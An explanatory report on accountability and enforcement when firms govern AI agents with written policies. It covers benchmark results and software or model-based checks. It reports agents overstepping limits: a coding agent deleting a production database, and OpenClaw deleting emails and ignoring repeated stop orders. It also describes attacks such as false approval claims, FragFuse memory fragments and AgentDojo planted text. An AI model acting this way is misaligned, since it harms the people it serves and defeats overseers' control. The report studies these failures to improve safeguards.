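# Accountability when a business governs AI agents only through written instructions

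## What a business controls when it instructs an AI agent in plain language

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) writes replies and also chooses and carries out actions. Businesses use agents to refund customers, change bookings, answer complaints and screen job applicants. A firm that buys an agent usually governs it by writing down, in ordinary language, what it may and may not do, much as it would brief a new employee. But the firm did not train the model, cannot inspect it, and often knows little about the product that connects its written rules to the model. When the agent breaks a rule, several companies have contributed to the result. The problem of accountability for AI agents is deciding which of these companies should answer for it, and whether any of them can.

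### From a written rule to an action

Take an invented travel agency with twelve employees. Its agent handles 50,000 customer conversations a year and can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds. The owner has given it three rules:

1. Never refund more than $200 without a manager's approval.
2. Confirm the customer's identity before changing a booking.
3. Be fair to customers in hardship.

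Nobody at the agency writes software. The owner typed the rules into a text box on the agent vendor's website, and the vendor's software copies them into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. A prose policy is a set of rules like these, written in ordinary language and given to the model as text.

Suppose a customer writes in to cancel a hotel booking. The vendor's software combines the vendor's own instructions, the agency's three rules, a description of each tool the agent can use, and the customer's message into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model may return a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as look up a booking. The vendor's software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The next output might be a tool call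 for a $180 refund. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing reply.

The model never handles the money. It produces a request that ordinary software carries out, and a program could check the request first and refuse it. The cycle as described includes no such check. The $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the text the model works from, so if the model produces a tool call for $900, the software will pay $900 unless somebody has built a check.

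The agency also cannot learn what the agent will do by watching it once. In conventional automation, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an agent's model determines the actions, their order and their number as the task unfolds, and that the same agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task. An instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot block it.

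Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey from IBM Research of how practitioners write and enforce rules for AI applications, calls this reliance on the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of its cases is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo has no objection to writing rules into a prompt, since they help to guide the model. The mistake is to take the description of good conduct for a mechanism that secures it. It is an easy mistake to make, because a prompt will accept any rule at all, including rules that conventional software could enforce exactly. (Engineers call reliance on the model soft enforcement, and a software block that works whatever the model produces hard enforcement.)

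### Why the three rules differ

The refund limit is exact, so a program can check it without understanding the travel business. The amount is a number, and the approval is either on record or not. The agency does have to settle some terms first, such as whether two $150 refunds on one booking count as $300 and whether a travel voucher is a refund. Managers also need to record their approval where the software can read it, because a customer's claim that a manager agreed is not approval. Once these points are settled, any two people who examine the same refund should reach the same verdict.

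The identity rule requires the agent to check a customer's identity before changing a booking. The change is the same in the booking system whether or not the check came first, so nobody can tell from the change alone whether the agent broke the rule. Kaptein and colleagues give a parallel case in which reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an email sent after reading confidential records may be a leak. Ordinary permissions help little because they allow or forbid a type of action regardless of what the agent did earlier. If an agency permits its agent to change bookings, that permission also covers customers whose identity hasn't been confirmed. Whoever checks this rule needs the conversation history and confirmation that the person who passed the identity check is the person who holds the booking.

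The hardship rule needs judgement. A customer who has just lost a job asks to cancel a $600 trip sold as non-refundable. A full refund, a credit for next year or a waived fee might each be fair, and two experienced managers could disagree. Baracaldo calls such rules fuzzy and accepts that soft enforcement is the best available for some of them. The rule can also conflict with the refund limit. The fair refund may be $350 when no manager is on duty, and the owner's three sentences do not cover that case. Baracaldo lists resolving conflicts between policies as an open problem in the field.

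### What a small firm can set

The agency's owner is using what the trade calls a no-code agent builder, a product for assembling an agent through forms and menus instead of programming. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce are well-known products with this kind of interface. The details vary, but a firm can typically set:

- the instructions, usually as free text
- the documents the agent may draw on, such as a refund policy or a price list
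- the tools it may use and the business accounts it connects to
- the circumstances in which it hands a conversation to a person

Some builders also let the firm choose among models or require a person's approval before a particular tool runs. Requiring approval moves part of the refund limit out of the prompt and into software. But a builder may offer approval only for every refund or for none, with no way to enter a threshold of $200. The owner then has to choose between approving each $15 refund by hand and trusting the sentence in the prompt. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer who has a lot of context to read and little time may do little more than rubber-stamp requests.

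Official figures on how many small firms use agents are sparse and date quickly. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 private firms with at least five employees, which ran from February to May 2025. *AI Adoption Research* found that 16 percent of firms used any AI and that 7 percent of those used agentic AI, or roughly one firm in ninety overall. That figure is almost certainly too low for late 2026. Overall AI use in the government's survey has since doubled to 32 percent, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

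Growth in the use of AI agents seems to have come mostly from big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. That group includes organisations with revenue of up to $1 billion, so we can infer little from the figure about a firm of twelve people.

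The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, reported from June 2026 data that industries most commonly adopted AI through free software and software purchased from outside suppliers. A firm that acquires an agent in either way depends on someone else's account of how it works.

### Four parties and what each controls

The agency's agent depends on two suppliers. The model developer trains the language model. The platform vendor builds the product in which the owner typed the rules, and usually pays the developer to use the model. The agency is the deploying business, or "deployer" in legal language. The affected person is usually a customer, but can be anyone the agent's conduct affects, such as a job applicant or a traveller whose booking a stranger has altered. One company can be both developer and vendor, since several model developers also sell agent products. The table shows the usual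 arrangement, which particular contracts and products may change.

| Party | Can change | Can see | Learns after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general behaviour; when to release and retire versions | Its own training and test results; some of the text passing through the model, depending on the contract | Often nothing, unless the vendor reports the case |
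| Platform vendor | Its own added instructions; which models it offers; how tools work; any software checks; what the customer's log contains | The sequence of messages, tool calls and results, within its privacy terms; not the reasons inside the model | Which step went wrong, if somebody complains; a refund that breaks one customer's rule looks like any other refund |
| Deploying business | Its prose policy; the documents and tools it connects; the settings the vendor offers; whether to use the agent at all | Transcripts, the vendor's log, and its own booking and payment records; seldom the vendor's added instructions | That the money went out or the booking changed, sometimes weeks later; rarely why |
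| Affected person | Only their own messages, and whether to complain or go elsewhere | Their side of the conversation and its outcome; usually not the rules | The harm itself, and whatever the business chooses or has a duty to disclose |

Different companies understand the rule and the system that carries it out. The agency knows that the limit is $200 and why. For the vendor, that limit is one line among all its customers' instructions, and the developer may never see it. The vendor can also switch to a newer model or revise its own instructions, and the agency's agent may start to behave differently even though the agency hasn't changed its instructions.

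The agency also has access to more transcripts than it can practically read. At two minutes a transcript, reading all 50,000 conversations would take about 1,670 hours, most of one employee's working year. In the DSIT survey, 84 percent of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking of what it produced. Most of those firms were using AI to process or generate text, where a person can read a draft before it is used, but an agent that issues refunds has usually acted before anyone reads the transcript.

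### Three conditions of accountability

Accountability for an agent's conduct has three conditions. Someone must explain what happened and why to those with a right to ask. Someone must have been able to prevent the conduct at the time. And someone must bear the consequences, whether a financial loss, a duty to compensate, a penalty or the loss of the work.

When a human clerk at the agency refunds $900 against instructions, all three conditions hold inside one small firm. The owner can ask the clerk for reasons and judge the answer. The owner could have limited what the clerk's login allows. The agency bears the loss, and the clerk may be fired. The person who wrote the rule also supervises the clerk, and has both a reason and the means to make the rule work.

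When an agent takes the clerk's place, some of the conditions can be met without the others. The agency can show from its records that $900 went out, and the vendor can produce the tool call that sent it, but neither can say with confidence why the model produced that call instead of a request for approval. The owner can ask the agent, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the refund.

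Prevention was also split between the vendor and the agency. The vendor could have put a check between the refund request and the payment, but it had no particular reason to treat the agency's $200 limit as more than words in a prompt. The agency had every reason to want the limit enforced, but inside the product it could do little except reword the instruction. Its one reliable option was to withhold the refund tool altogether, which would have meant giving up much of what it bought the agent for.

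The consequences, meanwhile, fall on the business using the agent and on its customers. The $900 leaves the agency's account. If the agent skips the identity check and a stranger cancels someone's flight, the traveller suffers first and will complain to the agency, perhaps without having heard of the vendor. A customer in hardship who gets a curt refusal may never learn that there was a rule about fairness. Unless a contract or a court shifts the loss, the vendor and the developer suffer only lost business or a damaged reputation. The companies best placed to make the agent follow the rule are therefore not the ones that bear the loss when it doesn't, so they have less reason to spend money on it.

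This separation varies with the rule and the product. If the vendor offers a field for a refund limit and the owner leaves it blank, the agency could have prevented a $900 refund and bears most of the blame. If no such field exists, the case against the vendor is stronger, particularly if it advertised that its agents follow a customer's policies. No setting would have guaranteed a fair answer under the hardship rule. The only options were to word the rule more clearly, test the agent better, or send hardship cases to a person.

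## How a written rule shapes an agent's conduct, and where it fails

The travel agency's agent will usually keep to the $200 limit, because developers train their models heavily to follow instructions. When it doesn't, the failure can arise at different points between the owner writing the rule and the agent making the payment. The agency has to rewrite a badly worded rule, but the vendor has to fix software that drops a rule halfway through a conversation.

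### The owner's sentence

The vendor's web form accepts the refund rule as written, but a new clerk would soon ask how to apply it. Does the limit apply to each booking or to each customer? If a manager writes "fine, refund the Lisbon trip" without naming an amount, does that cover $1,400? How does the limit apply to a customer who paid in euros?

When a written rule leaves a case open, the agent decides it during a live conversation, one case at a time, and may decide the same case differently on different days. Both decisions comply with the rule, and the log will not mark either one as an error.

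### The instructions around it

The vendor's software adds its own instructions to the owner's three rules, covering matters such as tone, formatting and when to use a tool. Suppose one of them tells the agent to resolve each request within a single conversation where it can. That is sensible for a help desk, but it conflicts with the refund limit whenever a large refund is due and no manager is at work. The system prompt contains both instructions but doesn't rank them. The owner, who can see only the refund limit, will read the transcript and conclude that the agent ignored a clear rule.

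The vendor's text also adds instructions. The owner wrote three, but the model may receive fifty, and the chance that it follows all of them falls quickly as the number grows. If a model follows each instruction 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it will follow all ten of a set of ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it will follow all ten about 90 percent of the time, and all fifty about 61 percent.

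Error rates also vary considerably with the kind of instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports success rates for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on single instructions that a program can check. The model avoided commas every time it was told to and avoided particular banned words 95 percent of the time, but it produced the required number of sentences only 73 percent of the time.

A heavier load can make a model less likely to follow each rule, so it is optimistic to assume that rules don't affect one another. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of load by giving a model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another, so a program can mark every replacement right or wrong. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 rules if 95 percent of the replacements had to be right. When the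 task called for replacements at full density, the figure fell to 18 or 19. These numbers don't transfer to a refund policy or to current models, but they suggest that the number of rules a model can follow isn't fixed, since the same model could follow only half as many when the task required more replacements.

### Vivint's missing surveys

Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, told its customer support agent to send a satisfaction survey at the end of every interaction, but in live service the agent sometimes didn't send one, for no apparent reason. The agent runs on Salesforce's Agentforce and went live to selected customers in June 2025, according to Salesforce. The Information, a technology news site, reported the case in December 2025, and Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025) gives a detailed account of that report.

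The survey rule has only one reading, calls for no judgement, and gives customers no reason to argue. Ambiguity therefore can't explain the failure, and the agent most likely left the instruction out. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, explained such failures in general by saying that language models start to omit instructions when given more than eight.

The figure of eight deserves some caution because it comes from an executive's reported remark and no published test supports it. Even GPT-4o mini followed several times as many rules when the rules were simple. The report also does not include how often Vivint's surveys failed.

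Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce, said that everyone at the company had trusted language models more a year earlier. Phil Mui, who leads software engineering for Salesforce's Agentforce, had written about "drift", in which an agent loses track of its main task after a customer asks about something else. An agent that is guiding a customer through a form may never return to the form. At the travel agency, a customer might start to cancel a booking, ask about visas, and then return to the cancellation without the agent ever checking their identity.

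Several outlets took this as a retreat from language models, and Salesforce objected. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, a spokesperson denied any backtracking and said the company was being more deliberate about where it used the models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had always held that "the LLM alone is not sufficient", and that 90 percent consistency was not acceptable in fields such as finance and healthcare. Keenan defended the company more warmly in *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, arguing that the model was only ever one component among many in business software, though customers were right to question vendors who had sold autonomy without guardrails.

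Salesforce's reply is fair but limited. The company kept using language models for conversation and stopped letting them control steps that must always happen. It was also selling a remedy, Agent Script, which lets a business set some steps in advance, so it had a commercial reason to describe the problem in those terms.

According to Salesforce's own technical material, the model in the earlier version of Agentforce made every decision as it went along, with no guaranteed path through a workflow. In *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, the company adds that its own first agents did not always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. A business that typed "always send a survey" into the earlier Agentforce was therefore relying on a guarantee that the product could not give.

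Vivint and Salesforce fixed the problem with what they call deterministic triggers, ordinary automation that sends the survey whenever an interaction ends. Software can detect the end of an interaction, so the task had never needed a language model. A travel agency with twelve employees can expect less help from a vendor, and would first have to notice that the surveys were missing.

### Rules that drop out of a long context

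A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. When a task's text nears that limit, many agent products replace the older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary leaves out some of the original text, which may include a rule.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an agent had lost one of its instructions. Yue had connected the agent, OpenClaw, to an email inbox and instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that the programmer and blogger Willison reproduced.

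The agent then began clearing the inbox. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., the last time in capitals, while the agent continued with a plan to loop until everything old was gone. Yue finally stopped the agent at the computer it was running on. Public records differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an attempt to delete them.

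Yue's explanation is compaction, which fits events up to the first deletion. It doesn't explain why the agent kept going after being told to stop, because those orders were new text that no earlier summary could have removed. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model in time, or the model's output continued regardless.

Another user suspected that the agent's rules conflicted, since its files might have contained standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Yue works on AI alignment and had access to the agent's files, but she still could not say for certain which kind of failure had occurred. The owner of a travel agency, who has only a transcript and a text box, is much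 less able to tell.

Where a rule is stored affects whether it stays in the agent's context. Tom's Hardware notes that instructions in the agent's memory file effectively survive compaction, whereas Yue had given hers in the conversation. The travel agency's $200 limit is unlikely to be lost because it is in the system prompt, which software typically sends in full every time. Facts from a long conversation are more likely to be lost. A summary might omit that the agent has already refunded $150 on the booking, or that the person writing failed the identity check an hour ago. The agent could then break a rule even though its full text is still in the context.

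### The customer's side of the text

The model produces its output one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece based on all the text so far, and the software picks one. When a customer asks for a $900 refund, the owner's rule makes the agent far more likely to request approval than to issue the refund. But everything else in the context also affects the probabilities, including what the customer writes.

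Suppose the customer says that a manager approved the full $900 yesterday, or the agent looks up the booking and finds an email from the hotel saying the guest must get all the money back. Neither text comes from the agency, and either could be false. Developers train models to give a system prompt priority over a customer's message, and to treat a document's contents as information rather than orders. But that priority is a learned tendency, and enough contrary text can outweigh it.

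The agent can't disregard outside text, because most of its work is acting on it. An email from a hotel that has closed for repairs is a good reason for a refund. A person in the same job would ask who sent the email and whether the sender has any say over the agency's money, and a model must judge both correctly from the text alone.

### The same words, a different action

At the last step, the output becomes a tool call for a refund, a request for a manager's approval, or a refusal. The outcome can vary from run to run, partly because software usually picks among the probable next pieces of text with some randomness. Small variations in context can also change what an agent does, as Salesforce acknowledges. An owner who tests the $900 request five times and sees five correct refusals may therefore still have an agent that sometimes pays it.

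A switch to a newer model can change how readily an agent acts. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, found that many models take the right actions but add helpful ones nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was better calibrated on this than Opus 4.6, which acted more readily.

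That update was an improvement, but owners write their rules to suit the model they have. An owner whose model gave too few goodwill credits might add a line telling it to be generous with them. A more eager successor could interpret the same line as a reason to give credits to everyone who complains. If the vendor switches models without notice, the owner will have tested only an agent that is no longer in service.

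### Testing agents against a written policy

Researchers measure how well agents handle written rules by testing them in a small simulated business. The best-known example for customer service is *τ²-Bench* (tau-squared bench), introduced at Sierra by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025). The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read or change a database. In the airline version, the database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, working from a short script of facts and goals. After the two converse and the agent uses its tools, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

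*PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks into those where the agent must make the correct change and those where it must refuse because the request would violate the policy. An agent that always agrees or always refuses will therefore fail. A telecom version adds difficulty because the customer also has tools. For example, the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode before a phone will work.

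Scores on the telecom version have risen very fast. In mid-2025, Barres and colleagues reported success rates of 34 percent for GPT-4.1, 42 percent for o4-mini and 49 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models now score 99.1 percent, according to the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm. In June 2026, the firm replaced the telecom test in its main index with a harder successor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The simulated customers may have caused some of the early failures, since Barres and colleagues found errors in 16 percent of their conversations, with 6 percent critical.

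The telecom test checks only the final state, so an agent that reached the right result in a way the policy forbids could still pass. A score of 99 percent therefore does not mean 99 percent compliance with the policy. A test of this design would miss a breach of the travel agency's identity rule.

The successor, τ³-Banking, comes closer to a real company's paperwork. Its policy is spread over 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, the customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, see that they interact and that the order of steps matters, and later reject a customer claim that contradicts the policy.

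When Sierra launched the test in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5 percent of tasks. Searching was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports a success rate of 40 percent even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4 percent of tasks, but only 20.6 percent reliably over repeated attempts. The best scores are now about 51 percent, with Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 within a point of one another in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. These scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones because Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted corrected tasks and grading in August, though it reported only small effects on its overall index.

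Unlike the previous two tests, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) separates failing to do a job from breaking a rule while doing it. Shepard and Salimans built it at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, from patterns of work on Zapier's platform. Agents must follow a policy document while working across several programs, such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database.

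In *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis describes a private set of 657 tasks whose results it checks against nearly 12,000 conditions. Some conditions are objectives the agent must achieve. The others are guardrails, which are already met at the start and which the agent must not break. A task's score is the share of its objectives the agent completes, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail.

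Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* in July 2026 with 48.6 percent, and every model in the launch group broke business rules, at rates between 0.46 and 1.26 violations per task. GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.5 percent by September. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November, now leads with 79.3 percent.

The gap between the share of objectives agents complete and the share they complete within the rules has also narrowed. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94 percent of objectives if violations are ignored and 79.3 percent if they count. If its violations fall evenly on easy and hard tasks, it breaks a rule on roughly one task in six. The same calculation gives roughly one task in three for July's leader, which completed 73 percent of objectives.

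Halving the rate in about four months is rapid progress, but one in six is still high for a business that handles money. Partial credit also inflates the scores. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6 percent of tasks.

A low violation count can be misleading, because guardrails are intact when a task begins and an agent that accomplishes almost nothing will leave them that way. For example, Gemma 3 27B, an older and much weaker model, averages 0.00 violations per task.

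### What better models can fix

Better models miss fewer instructions. IFBench tests whether models follow precise instructions, often several at once, such as writing three sentences in a casual tone that include one word and leave out another (Ai2, 2026). Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its index in June because it no longer separated the leading models. Lapses like Vivint's missing surveys should therefore become rarer as vendors move to newer models. If 5,000 of the travel agency's conversations a year involve a refund above the limit, an agent that misses the rule one time in twenty makes 250 mistakes, while one that misses it one time in a thousand makes five.

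Agents have become better at handling interacting policies and claims that contradict them, but this progress is less complete, as the banking scores show. Compaction depends partly on the vendor, which decides what its software must keep. A larger context window delays the problem, and a better model may write a better summary, but the owner can't inspect either one from a settings page.

A better model does not help when a rule has two fair readings, because there is no single correct output to find. Sierra had to correct tasks in the airline, retail and telecom versions of its τ-bench benchmark after outside audits, including one from Amazon, found ambiguities and wrong expected actions. Specialists had written the benchmark's policies for a test in which every task was supposed to have one right answer. Until they decided what that answer was, a model could fail a task by choosing a reasonable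 reading.

A capable model could notice the ambiguity and ask, and an agent that hands the Lisbon refund to a manager has done the right thing. Someone at the agency still has to decide whether the approval covered $1,400 and write the decision into the rule. However, a decision like this can't settle the hardship rule in advance.

Greater consistency can also make an unintended reading of a rule more expensive. If an agent treats two $150 refunds sometimes as one $300 refund and sometimes as two separate ones, the inconsistency will be visible, and somebody may ask about it. An agent that always treats them as separate will pay every customer who splits a claim, and its transcripts will look orderly.

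## Turning written rules into software checks

A software check on the $200 limit would be at least as consistent as a very reliable agent. It would catch either all split claims or none, depending on what its author decided. It has an advantage over the agent because nothing a customer writes can change its result. The agency needs to know which of its rules can become such checks, who would write them, and how an owner who can't read code could tell whether they are right.

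Baracaldo sorts the options by how strict or fuzzy the rule is and how soft or hard the enforcement is. A strict rule suits hard enforcement, as when a program searches a reply for a list of forbidden words. A fuzzy rule may have to rely on soft enforcement, since no program can establish for certain that a reply flatters the user. Leaving a strict rule to soft enforcement is an avoidable error when a program could have applied it. Some systems between these extremes split a long instruction into small steps, check each result and repeat any step that fails.

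The agency's refund limit is an example of the avoidable error. Whether software can enforce the identity rule depends on how customers confirm their identity. If they type in a code sent to the email address on the booking, software can record who passed and for which booking, and block any change without that record. If they answer a few questions and someone has to judge the answers, only a model or a person can apply the rule. The hardship rule is fuzzy no matter how the owner words it.

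A hard check also has to be placed where the agent can't bypass it. Baracaldo recommends an arrangement that security engineers already use for databases. One component intercepts every request, another decides whether the rules allow it, and the rules are stored separately so that a firm can change them without rebuilding the application. Better training makes the model more reliable, but Baracaldo still counts it as only one layer of defence.

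### A second model as reviewer

A business can add a check without translating its policy into code by having another model read the policy. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a reviewing model between the agent and its tools. When the agent produces a tool call that would change a record, the software holds the call and sends it to the reviewer with the full policy, the conversation so far and a checklist for that tool, which a model wrote in advance from the policy. The reviewer marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing. Calls that only look something up skip the review.

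Kang and colleagues tried this on the airline version of τ²-bench with three commercial models, all since overtaken. They counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. Adding the reviewer raised the success rate from 46 to 58 percent for GPT-5.4, from 72 to 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48 to 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the reviewer, all three agents handled all 24 forbidden requests correctly in all four attempts. GPT-5.4's entire gain came from these requests. It completed only 5 of the 26 tasks that called for a permitted change, the same number as without the reviewer.

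The reviewer relies heavily on the conversation. Of 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 depend on something the customer said or the agent looked up earlier. When Kang and colleagues withheld the dialogue from the reviewer, none of 104 attempts at a permitted change succeeded. They also prove that a check based only on the booking call cannot always be right, because the same call can be right after a customer has said yes and wrong before. ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into program code, also had no access to the conversation in the version they tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut the number of permitted changes that the agent completed reliably from 13 to 5.

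Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself, and results from Kang and colleagues offer some support. When GPT-5.4 reconsidered its own pending calls, with the same policy and checklist, the success rate rose only to 50 percent. With a separate reviewer running on the same model, it reached 58 percent.

But a reviewer that reads the conversation can be misled by what the customer says. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of forbidden requests handled correctly every time fell from 24 to 21. A customer of the travel agency could likewise claim that a manager agreed to a $900 refund. Deliberate attacks can do worse, such as FragFuse, which Baracaldo describes as getting past several model-based guards by storing a forbidden instruction in the agent's memory in harmless-looking pieces. The reviewer also examines only tool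 calls, so it would miss an agent that wrongly promises a refund in a reply.

*PolicyGuide*, by the same three researchers, tries to catch mistakes before the final action. A model converts the policy once into a flowchart. After each customer message, a reviewing model works out where every open request stands on the chart and gives the agent the next step. The share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose most in the telecom test, where repairs have to happen in a set order, from 19 to 61 percent. The average across airline, retail and telecom rose from 42 to 62 percent, though the retail gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

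The system costs about $0.40 a conversation, which for the travel agency would come to $20,000 a year. After each customer message, the software intercepts only the first unauthorised change, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the reviewer stops working, the agent continues unchecked. Both design choices keep conversations from stalling, which is reasonable when the software is giving guidance but not when it is enforcing a limit on payments.

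### Translating the policy once

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model to translate the policy into rules before the agent goes into service, then enforces those rules without a model. A program first splits the policy into clauses. For each clause, the model proposes a condition for blocking and the tools it applies to. It must choose the condition from a list that a person has prepared, such as "the customer has not confirmed" or "the fare is basic economy". The model goes through the policy five times. Another program then tests whether each proposed rule could work at all, repairs or discards those that couldn't, and keeps the rules that appear in most of the five runs.

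The result is a short rulebook, with ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. While the agent works, ordinary software compares each tool call with these rules in a few millionths of a second. The software takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't get a change approved by writing that the customer agreed.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with an agent running on Gemma 4 26B, an open model that is small enough for a firm to run on its own machines but much less capable than the leading models. They measured violations with a separate set of rules written by hand and counted only tool calls that changed a record.

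| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made without the check | 353 | 611 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Changes made with the check | 116 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Share without and with the check, on a looser reading of one clause | 36.8% and 2.6% | 13.6% and 5.3% |

The ambiguous clause requires the customer's explicit yes before any change. Read strictly, it requires a separate yes for each change, but read more loosely, it lets a single yes cover everything the agent has just listed. More than two fifths of the airline agent's apparent violations depend on which reading is used.

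A leading model would probably break fewer rules unaided, so a firm with a better agent should expect a smaller improvement. The rules carry over between models. The same ten airline rules cut violations by a second agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9 to 7.1 percent of changes, though that agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

On the airline test, the share of conversations in which Gemma completed the task without breaking a rule rose from 32 to 48 percent with the check, so the check did not reduce violations there by stopping the agent from working. In retail, the share rose from 41 to 48 percent on the strict reading of the confirmation clause and hardly changed on the looser one.

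Some clauses were never translated into software checks. In retail, two such clauses accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. One covered where a refund may go, and the other covered exchanging an item for an identical one. A missed clause produces no error message, so the business wrongly believes that software enforces the rule.

The rules the model did propose were often unusable. Structural defects appeared in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37 percent) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13 percent). One kind of defective rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. Another checked a detail that the tool never receives. When Yu and colleagues switched off the tests for such defects and translated the policies again, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

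Using a stronger model to translate the policy doesn't remove the problem. Yu and colleagues also had a leading model translate the airline policy into software checks, at a cost of $1.02. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools until the customer had authenticated, but the system had no tool for authenticating customers.

Even the rules that passed every test blocked some legitimate work. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule on the tool that changes flights. The same tool handles cabin upgrades, which the policy allows, so the software blocked those too. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it. In another conversation, a customer agreed to a booking, but the booking call failed on a formatting error. The software blocked the agent's second try because it treated the customer's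 approval as already used, and the agent apologised and passed the customer to a person.

The checks reduced success at ordinary tasks far more where the agent's job was to act on what it read. Yu and colleagues ran further trials on AgentDojo, a test that uses planted text to try to hijack the agent. For banking, they wrote a rule that allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or already paid. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 percent to zero, and success at ordinary tasks fell from 79 to 71 percent. A similar rule for workplace messaging cut success at ordinary tasks from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. The agent might be asked to summarise an article that a colleague had posted, for example, but the rule blocked it from opening a link the user hadn't named. A travel agency's agent does both kinds of work, because it refunds known customers and also writes to hotels whose addresses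 it finds in documents.

### The refund limit as a check

The agency's $200 rule needs only a few lines, written here in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program:

```
before issue_refund(booking, amount):
    total = amount + refunds already paid on booking
    if total <= 200: allow
    if a manager's approval for booking covers total: allow
    otherwise: block, and reply "request approval first"
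```

The software runs these lines each time the agent calls the refund tool. It looks for the approval in a record that only a manager's login can write to, so a customer's claim in the conversation has no effect.

The lines also settle questions that the owner's sentence left open. The software counts refunds by booking, lets through a refund of exactly $200 and requires each approval to state an amount. The outline still doesn't cover vouchers or euros, so a programmer who wasn't told the agency's practice would have to guess how to handle them.

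Now suppose that a model translates the owner's sentence and gets it slightly wrong:

```
before any tool call:
    if the customer has asked for a refund over 200
       and no manager's approval is on record: block
```

This check stops the agent from requesting approval, even though it looks stricter and safer at first. The agent makes that request through a tool, and "any tool call" includes that one. When a customer asks for a $900 refund, the software blocks both the refund and the request for approval because no approval exists yet. The customer will get nothing through the agent unless a manager happens to record an approval without being asked. Nothing will look wrong in the log of that conversation, because the agent never breached the limit.

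Yu and colleagues found this deadlock in real output. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, and the model turned that sentence into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so every tool would have stayed blocked. Their program repairs the rule by exempting any tool that can satisfy its condition. Because the program examines rules one at a time, it can miss a pair in which each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other's condition.

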